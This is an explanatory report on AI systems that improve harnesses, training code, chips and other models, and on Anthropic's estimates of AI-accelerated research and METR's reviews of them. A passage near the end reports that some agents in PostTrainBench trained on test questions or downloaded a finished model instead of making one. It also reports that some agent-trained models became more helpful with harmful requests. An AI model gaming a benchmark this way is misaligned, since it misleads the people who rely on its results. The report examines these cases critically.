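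OpenAI trains its models with both settings switched on, so the standard harness removes something they have learned to rely on. ARC Prize keeps it because a shared, minimal interface makes different companies' models comparable. Scores from the two setups measure different things, so mixing them is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% under that harness, still a huge improvement, and one attributable to the model. The other 37 points came from a different harness, which people designed.

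### Why these loops may level off

One limit on these gains is the unchanged model. Suppose a model could solve 65% of a benchmark with the best possible harness but solves 20% with its current one. The first rewrite closes a third of that gap, adding 15 percentage points. The new agent is better at improving its harness and closes half of the remaining gap, adding another 15. The next closes two thirds and adds 10, and the one after that closes three quarters but adds fewer than 4. The loop looks self-sustaining for the first two rounds, but the gains then shrink even though each agent is better at improving than the last, because the ceiling stays at 65%.

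University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) notes that a fixed test also limits improvement, which slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. It describes a new method for overcoming this limit, which Srikanth and colleagues summarise as evolving the tests alongside the agents.

Small gains are also expensive to detect. If an agent solves about half of its tasks, its score on 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Reducing that error to one point takes about 2,500 attempts, which would cost roughly $14,600 per candidate at the prices Zhang and colleagues paid on SWE-bench. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many attempts. AIDE² already rejected several rewrites over differences smaller than the noise.

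Changes developed on narrow tasks are less useful elsewhere, as the Polyglot agent's small gain on SWE-bench suggests. The search procedure can also limit improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose parents or kept its archive. Later systems relax this restriction. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on whole lines of descent, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to make changes. A better search may find good harnesses sooner, but the model still limits how well they can perform.

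### Whether better harnesses help build the next model

The model doesn't stay fixed for long, though. If an improved agent helps a laboratory train a better model, the limit on what the agent can do rises, and the search for a better harness can start again. Some of AIDE²'s tasks involve training models, so it is closer to this than the Darwin Gödel Machine is. Harness features can also become part of training, as when OpenAI trains models with retained reasoning.

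How much this helps depends on whether harness gains survive a change of model. Srikanth and colleagues tried their first and final agents with newer models. On ALE-Bench, the final agent did better than the first with all three models they tested, and Gemini 3 Flash in the evolved harness beat the much stronger Claude Fable 5 in the original one. On MLE-Bench, where agents train models, the evolved harness did not measurably change Fable 5's results. Zhang and colleagues accept that stronger models have allowed simpler harnesses on current coding benchmarks, but they expect harder tasks to still require tools, parallel work and external memory. Neither group used its improved agent to produce a new language model, so whether a better harness helps produce a better successor model remains untested in both studies. Systems that change the training process itself provide more direct evidence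 on that question.

The same reasoning applies to a commercial coding agent that writes its own code, as Claude Code reportedly does. Chen and colleagues complain that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover very different ambitions, and they sort systems partly by what they improve: their behaviour in use, their training, their evaluator or the research process. Claude Code's work on itself belongs in the first group, behaviour in use. If it writes itself a better file-editing tool, its users finish more work with the same model. That is a tool improvement, whether a person or the agent wrote the code. It contributes to recursive self-improvement only to the extent that it also helps Anthropic build the next model, and coding is only one part of that work.

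## AI systems that improve training code, chips and other models

AI has already changed several things that go into making new models. At Google, it sped up part of the code that trains the company's Gemini language models. OpenAI's models helped engineers design a chip. In two experiments in 2026, agents did all of the post-training for a mid-sized model. People chose the goal in each of these cases, and the well-documented gains came where someone had given the AI a way to score its results. When researchers gave agents a research question without a way to score the answer, the agents could handle the engineering but failed at the research.

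### How a 23% gain became a 1% gain

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer first gives it instructions, a program to start from and an evaluator, a separate program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from a database and asks a language model to modify them. It compiles and scores the new versions, and adds only the highest-ranked correct ones to the database, where later rounds can build on them. Its selection also favours variety, for instance in length or complexity, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's does.

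AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a small routine that runs directly on a chip, which multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel has to cut each matrix into tiles that the chip can handle, and the best way to do this depends on the hardware. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve was given only measured running times, with no details of the hardware, and still found a tiling rule that beat the one human experts had designed. The kernel became 23% faster on average. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

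Those two figures imply that the kernel originally took up only about 5% of training time. The table shows the calculation, with the original training time set to 100.

| Part of training | Before | Kernel 23% faster | Kernel takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| This kernel | 5.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Everything else | 94.7 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Total | 100 | 99.0 | 94.7 |

Amdahl's law applies here too, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved about 5%. Google's engineers also chose the kernel deliberately. Alexander Novikov, one of AlphaEvolve's developers, told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces where a speed-up will have the most impact.

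Cutting training time by 1% saves a lot of money for a company that trains very large models, but it does little to speed up progress. If a company's computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues give for the world's stock of AI chips, it would grow 1% in about three days. Halving the training time would take 69 such cuts.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a kernel used in most language models, by up to 32.5%. Google Cloud says that AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. At Meta, a similar system made kernels for production workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast, according to *KernelEvolve* (2025). In one case, the system merged a matrix multiplication with the next step and found tile sizes that kept the intermediate results on the chip.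 Human experts might have thought of merging the steps, but finding the right tile sizes takes a lot of trial and error.

Saving labour may matter more than speeding up any one kernel. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, and at Meta the same work went from weeks to hours. Engineers could then optimise kernels that had never been worth their time, although these would usually take up even less of the training run.

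This is a feedback loop, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and the kernel it tuned helps train them. But finishing training 1% sooner barely improves the next Gemini, and tuning the same kernel again yields less.

### Chips

AI's contribution to chip design is harder to measure. AlphaEvolve proposed a change to a circuit in Google's AI chips, and VentureBeat reports that the chip's designers checked it for correctness before including it in an upcoming design. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, a chip it had developed with the chip company Broadcom. It said the work had taken nine months from design to production, "accelerated by OpenAI's models". In August OpenAI added that earlier models had helped the team design the chip and get it running, and that its latest models were speeding up the work of programming it.

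Tom's Hardware counts the nine months as ending at tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and calls that extremely fast. It also says it is unclear whether the two companies used AI extensively. Isolating AI's contribution would require knowing how long the same engineers would have taken without it, and Broadcom's long experience with custom chips is an obvious alternative explanation for the speed.

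Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that the chip outperformed chips from Nvidia and others at running several open models in OpenAI's benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure the chip as a whole, so they don't show how much AI contributed to its design. Jalapeño is an inference chip, meaning that it runs finished models. It could help with training indirectly, since reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a very large number of attempts, but OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems in place by the end of 2026. Any feedback through hardware is also slower, because chips have to be manufactured and data centers built, while a new kernel can go into the next training run.

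### From five-minute experiments to a 30-billion-parameter model

Agents can also search for better ways to train a model. The best-known small example is Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026), in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model, and checks a fixed measure such as its prediction error. Karpathy chose the measure and the starting code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists autoresearch among the research tasks that a program can score. Each experiment lasts five minutes, so the agent can run up to 96 in an eight-hour night, and a bad idea wastes only five minutes.

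Experiments on large models are much more expensive. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) point out that public demonstrations of this kind had used models with about 124 million parameters (weights), a size at which researchers can repeat a run many times to average out luck. The system they built at Amazon post-trained a model with 30 billion parameters, a size at which each result takes hours or days.

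They entered it in a public logic-puzzle competition set up by NVIDIA, the chip company. People wrote and checked a complete starting package, which included the base model, data-preparation code, and training and evaluation programs. In each round, eight agents received separate copies. One ran the package unchanged to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as changes to the mix of training data. Another agent read all the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round, recording what had worked and what to avoid. Every round restarted from the original package, so only these instructions carried forward.

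| Round | Internal test score | Score on the public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting package | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The system scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026. Most of its score came from the starting package, and the agents added 0.06 without human help. The public leaderboard both guided their search and measured the result, so 0.86 may slightly overstate the final model's performance. Human competitors could use the leaderboard in the same way.

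Shi and colleagues put more weight on round 3. The agents had found that the model was weak on equation puzzles and trained it heavily on them. Its score on those puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, which pushed the internal score to a record, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The supervising agent then told the agents in the next round to accept lower internal scores if a change seemed likely to help on the leaderboard. Shi and colleagues call this discovery rather than optimisation because the system changed what it counted as evidence.

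That reading is generous, because people had already specified in the supervising agent's fixed rules that the leaderboard was authoritative and that a gap between the two scores was a warning. The agent applied the rule sensibly, which many human competitors fail to do, but it did not have to invent the idea. There was also only one campaign, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has replicated it. They ran the same system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, which shows that the process runs at that size, but not that the results were good, because there were no human entries to compare against.

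### RSI Arena: ten agents train an assistant

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a broader goal than a competition with one score. They had to turn a base model into an assistant that people would like to use. Ten models from different companies took part, each running as an agent in the same harness. Each agent started from the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model, which had not learned to stop at the end of an answer.

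Each agent had six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips used to train models) on a shared cluster, and $300 for its own model calls. It chose the data, wrote the training code, made its own tests and decided which version to submit. Huang and colleagues supplied the base model, the cluster, the harness and the checks on submissions. The agents could also use the public internet, and all ten began by training on public collections of example instructions and answers. Six then used published methods for training on people's preferences. The agents therefore built a familiar kind of training process from existing data and methods, as many human teams do.

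The instructions named no target benchmark. After the six days, Huang and colleagues tested the models on 20 benchmarks and asked visitors, at a conference and online, to choose between pairs of anonymous answers. As a reference they used NVIDIA Instruct, the assistant that NVIDIA itself had made from the same base model. They measured progress on each benchmark as

100 × (agent's model − base model) / (NVIDIA Instruct − base model)

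If the base model scores 20, NVIDIA Instruct 60 and the agent's model 50, the agent has closed 75% of the gap. The table gives the median over 12 benchmarks for six of the ten agents. It also gives their ratings from the human votes, adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of votes between them.

| Agent that did the training | GPU-hours used | Gap closed on benchmarks | Human rating |
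|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | 47% | 1,038 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | 57% | 1,002 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | 938 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | 887 |
| NVIDIA Instruct (made by people) | | 100% | 1,094 |

All ten agents produced a working assistant, and voters rated the best one level with NVIDIA's after the adjustment. Before the adjustment, NVIDIA's led by 1,182 to 1,161. The comparison also slightly favors the agents, because NVIDIA Instruct ran with extended reasoning turned off. Muse Spark's model scored 66.7 on a mathematics contest, compared with 21.7 for NVIDIA Instruct, mainly because Muse Spark had trained it to write long chains of reasoning, but people rated it eighth of the ten.

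The agents spent much of their time dealing with memory errors, full disks and queues. GLM-5.3 spent seven hours and 39 test jobs on a standard training program, then wrote its own, which ran about seven times as fast. The model it trained closed 52% of the gap, behind two others, so a sevenfold speedup in one component again didn't decide the outcome. People had to step in once the agents' jobs began reserving so much memory that GPUs sat idle.

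In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap to NVIDIA Instruct in the human ratings, but benchmark scores rose by a median of only two points. DeepSeek's model made the largest gain with voters, 172 points, while its typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (word fragments). One agent concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever". But the ratings adjust for length, and another model gained 98 points with answers no longer than before, so longer answers don't explain all of the improvement. The agents had extra training time as well as the votes, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

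Both experiments show that agents can now run post-training from start to finish, which takes a laboratory team weeks. They don't show a self-improvement loop. The RSI Arena agents trained a separate, smaller model, and as Huang and colleagues point out, the models that did the research stayed unchanged. NVIDIA's engineers had also already shown what was achievable with this base model. Only ten of the 120 benchmark scores used for the first-stage medians were higher than NVIDIA Instruct's. Matching a published result is useful to a company, but a frontier laboratory needs to beat the best existing result.

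### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work where nobody had defined success in advance. They took the central questions from two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the original authors then graded the result as conference reviewers. In this setup, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

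One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data reaching a model for tables. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness, had six days, $3,000 for model calls and separate credit for GPUs. The authors gave the first paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the second 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

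The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with people stepping in to fix one fault in the harness. The researchers had surveyed 11 colleagues beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The graders also found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and close to their own first attempts.

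The agent responded poorly when those ideas first produced bad results. In the persona study, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other study, it ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on small or artificial datasets, and spent the rest of the week writing a paper arguing that no such method worked. Viet Nguyen, who graded the work, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap".

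The agents' harness included an AI reviewer, which noticed many of the same faults as the human graders and did not recommend acceptance in any of 15 rounds. A more lenient outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. They responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Both runs left more than half of the budget for model calls unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, they saw most of the same problems, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

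Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, the scores were not close to acceptance, and the team has released the reviews and code for others to check. The more serious limitation is that Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model by the autumn, and the researchers could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

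### A test of judgment about experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure the judgment that those agents seemed to lack. They built eight AI research tasks and split the work between two agents. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same arrangement, and their best attempt on each task became the standard.

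The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has not accelerated and has doubled about every 15 months throughout. The two trends can differ because progress on these tasks slows as a run goes on. Suppose the expert reaches 90% of the final score after 10 hours and needs all 40 to reach 100%. A model that ends at 90% has a multiplier of 0.25, while one that ends at 100% has a multiplier of 1, so a result that is one ninth better counts as a fourfold gain in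 efficiency. A laboratory short of computing power would care more about the multiplier than about the quality of the final result.

Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on this test, close to the best human experts. But it also wrote both of the papers that Kirgis and colleagues' graders rejected. The tasks differ in many ways. Notably, every experiment in TasteVal returns a score on a validation set (data held back from training), and that score closely predicts the final result.

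Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of hiding the score on four tasks. The models were told only that a score existed, and had to find their own way to judge progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the score visible. Opus 5.0 often built a test from public data to match its prediction of what the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data as a test, and the results often predicted the final score poorly.

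Another weakness was that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, whereas the strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varies from run to run and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Success on the tasks seems to depend on combining known methods skillfully, so the results are weak evidence of whether experts or models would have better new ideas.

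In a smaller study, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), models also proposed many worthwhile experiments but showed little ability to tell which were best. Six models read seven recent papers, proposed follow-up experiments and ranked them before anyone ran them. Other models judged 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. But picking the experiment that the proposing model ranked first was not measurably better than picking the one it wrote down first.

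### Why a clear score makes the difference

An agent with a reliable score can try all its ideas and keep the ones that score well, without knowing in advance which are good. Suppose it has 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are real improvements, and a check that passes 90% of the good ones. The usefulness of the process then depends almost entirely on how often the check also passes a bad idea.

| Bad ideas that pass the check | Good ideas accepted | Bad ideas accepted | Share of accepted ideas that are good |
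|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 30% | 18 | 294 | 6% |

The agent is equally creative in every row of the table. Kernels belong near the top because a computer can test whether their output is correct and time them as often as necessary. Other tests of training speed belong there too, such as Anthropic's 52-fold result on training code and OpenAI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra. In A-Evolve-Training, the internal score was a good check until the agents learned to raise it directly. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the reviewer in the agents' own harness rejected every draft, while the outside tool recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human graders later rejected. The harness reviewer's rejections were correct, but because it rejected everything, the agents could not use it to tell a better direction from a worse one.

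An agent can also use a score to judge how far it still has to go. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 of its 144 hours in RSI Arena, when its model answered 59 of the 60 questions on a test the agent had written. A harder test would have given it a reason to continue.

The drawback, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine, is that an agent may pursue a higher score and neglect what the score is meant to measure. Huang and colleagues report that in PostTrainBench, where agents train a small model for one named benchmark, some agents trained it on the test questions or downloaded a finished model instead of making one. Their own agents did neither, but the instructions didn't mention safety, and three of the ten first-stage models helped more with harmful requests than the base model had. After training on the votes, MiniMax's model rose from 2.6 to 24.5 on the same measure of harmful help, while its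 human rating improved.

How much these limits slow AI research depends on how much of the work has a clear score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know what share of frontier development has one. Laboratories constantly measure speed, prediction error and benchmark results, and an agent that improves those numbers could contribute a great deal without writing a good paper. Somebody still has to decide which numbers are worth improving and notice when they no longer measure real progress.

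## Anthropic's own figures on AI in its research

Anthropic's published figures show that Claude writes most of the company's code and handles a growing share of its research tasks, but most of the figures don't measure how much sooner the next model arrives. Anthropic's safety policy includes a closer measure, a test of whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic answered no in August 2026 and yes in November, basing the second answer on what it expected from future models.

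### How much code Claude writes

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. Anthropic calls the 80% conservative because its tracing has gaps and because automatic code generators produced some of the lines not credited to Claude. Differences in what people count may also explain why Boris Cherny gave a higher share than the company's spokesperson did.

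The share alone can't show whether anyone works faster. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now writes 20 and Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% and output is unchanged. If the engineer still writes 100 and Claude adds 400, the share is again 80%, but output is five times as high.

Anthropic therefore also counts the lines of code that each engineer merges per day. The count stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the count measures quantity and not quality. The overstatement could be large, since Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code grew far more than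 finished software.

Anthropic staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Claude also reviews every proposed change before it is merged. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had missed those bugs, but the test doesn't measure how many new bugs Claude's own code introduces.

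Some of the added work would never have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the project is an extreme case of what METR calls a "Cadillac task".

### What staff say about their own output

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much more they get done with AI. In November 2025, heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of two times. In March 2026, 130 employees on research teams compared working with Claude Mythos Preview to working without AI, and reported a median uplift of about four times. According to The Indian Express, staff reported an average of about 12 times in the autumn, double their figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

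The March question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude Cadillac tasks. It still relied on people's estimates of their own speed. METR's first trial found such estimates to be badly wrong, and Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower. Comparing work with and without AI also gets harder as people get used to the tools. One employee told colleagues that they had not written any code for about five months, so they would have to guess how fast they would be without AI. The surveys reached different groups by different methods, and the latest figures come from informal polls, so the rise from two to 12 is not a measured trend.

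Records of actual sessions don't rely on people's memory. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In one such session, Claude investigated why a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. It tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days. But a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic warns that the success rate can change in the short term because people ask for different things.

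### Experiments with a fixed goal

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

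Suppose the original code takes 52 minutes. Opus 4 would cut that to about 17 minutes, the skilled person to 13, and Mythos Preview to one. This is strong evidence that Claude became much better at a real part of the job within a year, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic trains models 52 times as fast. As the company points out, the result depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and engineers have already removed much of the waste from code that trains a frontier model. When AlphaEvolve tuned one routine in Gemini's training, it shortened the whole run by 1%. The human figure covers at most a day's work, so it doesn't show how much faster a person could make the code in a week.

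Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents choose their own experiments on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

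People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. As in the outside experiments, the agents did well when they had a score to improve.

### Whether Claude picks better next steps than researchers

Anthropic tried to measure research judgment more directly. In real coding sessions from January to March 2026, it found 129 moments when a researcher chose a direction that turned out badly. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

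These percentages come only from moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, so they don't show that Claude now has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's move only about 20% of the time.

How often Claude would beat researchers overall depends on how often the researchers choose poorly. The calculation below assumes that every decision resembles those in one of the two sets, and that Claude wins 64% of the time in the first and 20% in the second.

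| Share of decisions in which the researcher chooses poorly | Share of all decisions in which Claude's choice is better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 70% | 51% |

Claude would come out ahead only if researchers chose poorly in more than two thirds of cases. The improvement from 51% to 64%, about 17 more wins out of 129, is more meaningful because both models were tested on the same moments. Anthropic treats it as an early signal. The judge was also a Claude model, which may prefer suggestions that resemble its own.

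### Three scenarios

Anthropic outlines three possible futures based on this evidence. In the first, progress stalls because the trends level off, or because chips and energy run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because every ability it can measure has followed the same curve so far. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading toward this future. In the third, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace of progress depends mainly on how much compute they have.

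One objection is that people still choose what to work on, and that this choice matters most. Anthropic replies that big ideas such as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Anthropic also thinks research taste may be another ability that models first lack and then acquire.

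Anthropic also argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research taste, but that doesn't follow. If choosing directions takes 5% of the work and AI reduces the other 95% to nothing, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to a factor of 20. That would be enormous, but better models couldn't increase it further unless they also took over some of the choosing. Anthropic already reports having more new ideas and projects than it can pursue.

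### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing a measure of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it is fully autonomous. At AL4, labelled "leads", AI can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level instruction, with people overseeing it. Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February and 26% in August. AI had at least a collaborative role in more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area.

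The rise looks abrupt partly because the 26% includes only work that has reached AL4, and a modest improvement can move many tasks past that threshold in a few months. The distribution of work across all the levels would show the speed of change better than the share above one threshold.

The 26% figure also doesn't translate directly into faster research. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and everything else stayed the same, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to oversee the work Claude leads.

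Anthropic used its own models as raters, and it acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. Ratings that are too high by the same amount every month would overstate the level but not the rise. If newer models give higher ratings than older ones would for the same work, part of the rise will come from the change in raters. Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other laboratories to publish similar figures, although no standard method exists yet.

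### What counts as doubling the pace

None of these numbers establishes whether Anthropic's models meet the threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the capabilities that call for stronger safety measures. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles.

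The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which would usually speed up progress by less. Cotra reads the version in force since July 2026 as also requiring a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Suppose a company's capability score used to rise 10 points a year on average, and 14 in its best long stretch. A new pace of 25 points a year would be 2.5 times the average but only about 1.8 times the best stretch, so it would not meet the threshold.

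AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling in speed, as opposed to new staff or more compute, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. That last condition is close to a claim of self-sustaining feedback, but it requires only a judgment about what is likely.

### The February report and METR's objections

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, addressed a different question, whether a model could fully automate research. Models had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, describes the most important question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements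 to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

Five of the 16 first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had had a different or easier threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

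METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. The procedure could still bias the result, because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so answers that were too low because someone had misunderstood the question went uncorrected. Anthropic also stated in the survey that it would use the results to rule a higher risk level in or out, and included a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

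METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence. Its own tests had found clear limits to the model's abilities, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a research field. METR's most important objection was to asking whether AI could fully automate research, because progress could speed up massively without full automation, for example if AI wrote all the code and ran and analysed every experiment while people only set the direction. It recommended that Anthropic track other indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research.

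Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but let it appear without redactions. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions only.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) describes a 186-page report covering February to July. In it, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Anthropic now considered how much faster research had become. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

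Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

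At a factor of 1.97, a year brings as much progress as about 23.6 months at the earlier pace. That is 11 days short of the threshold, a gap much too small for anyone to measure. The public statement described the central estimate accurately but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold.

The cause of the speed-up was just as uncertain. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 acceleration, but believed AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trends. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking they had not.

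### Estimates in the autumn

Anthropic continued to publish estimates in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Zvi reports that the estimated acceleration was at least 1.5 times in the card for Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR independently estimated about 1.9 times in November.

The differences between these figures reflect the evidence used for each estimate more than any change in Anthropic's pace between August and November. The first published figure is a lower bound, the last includes unreleased models, and one of the indicators behind the August report had already implied 1.97.

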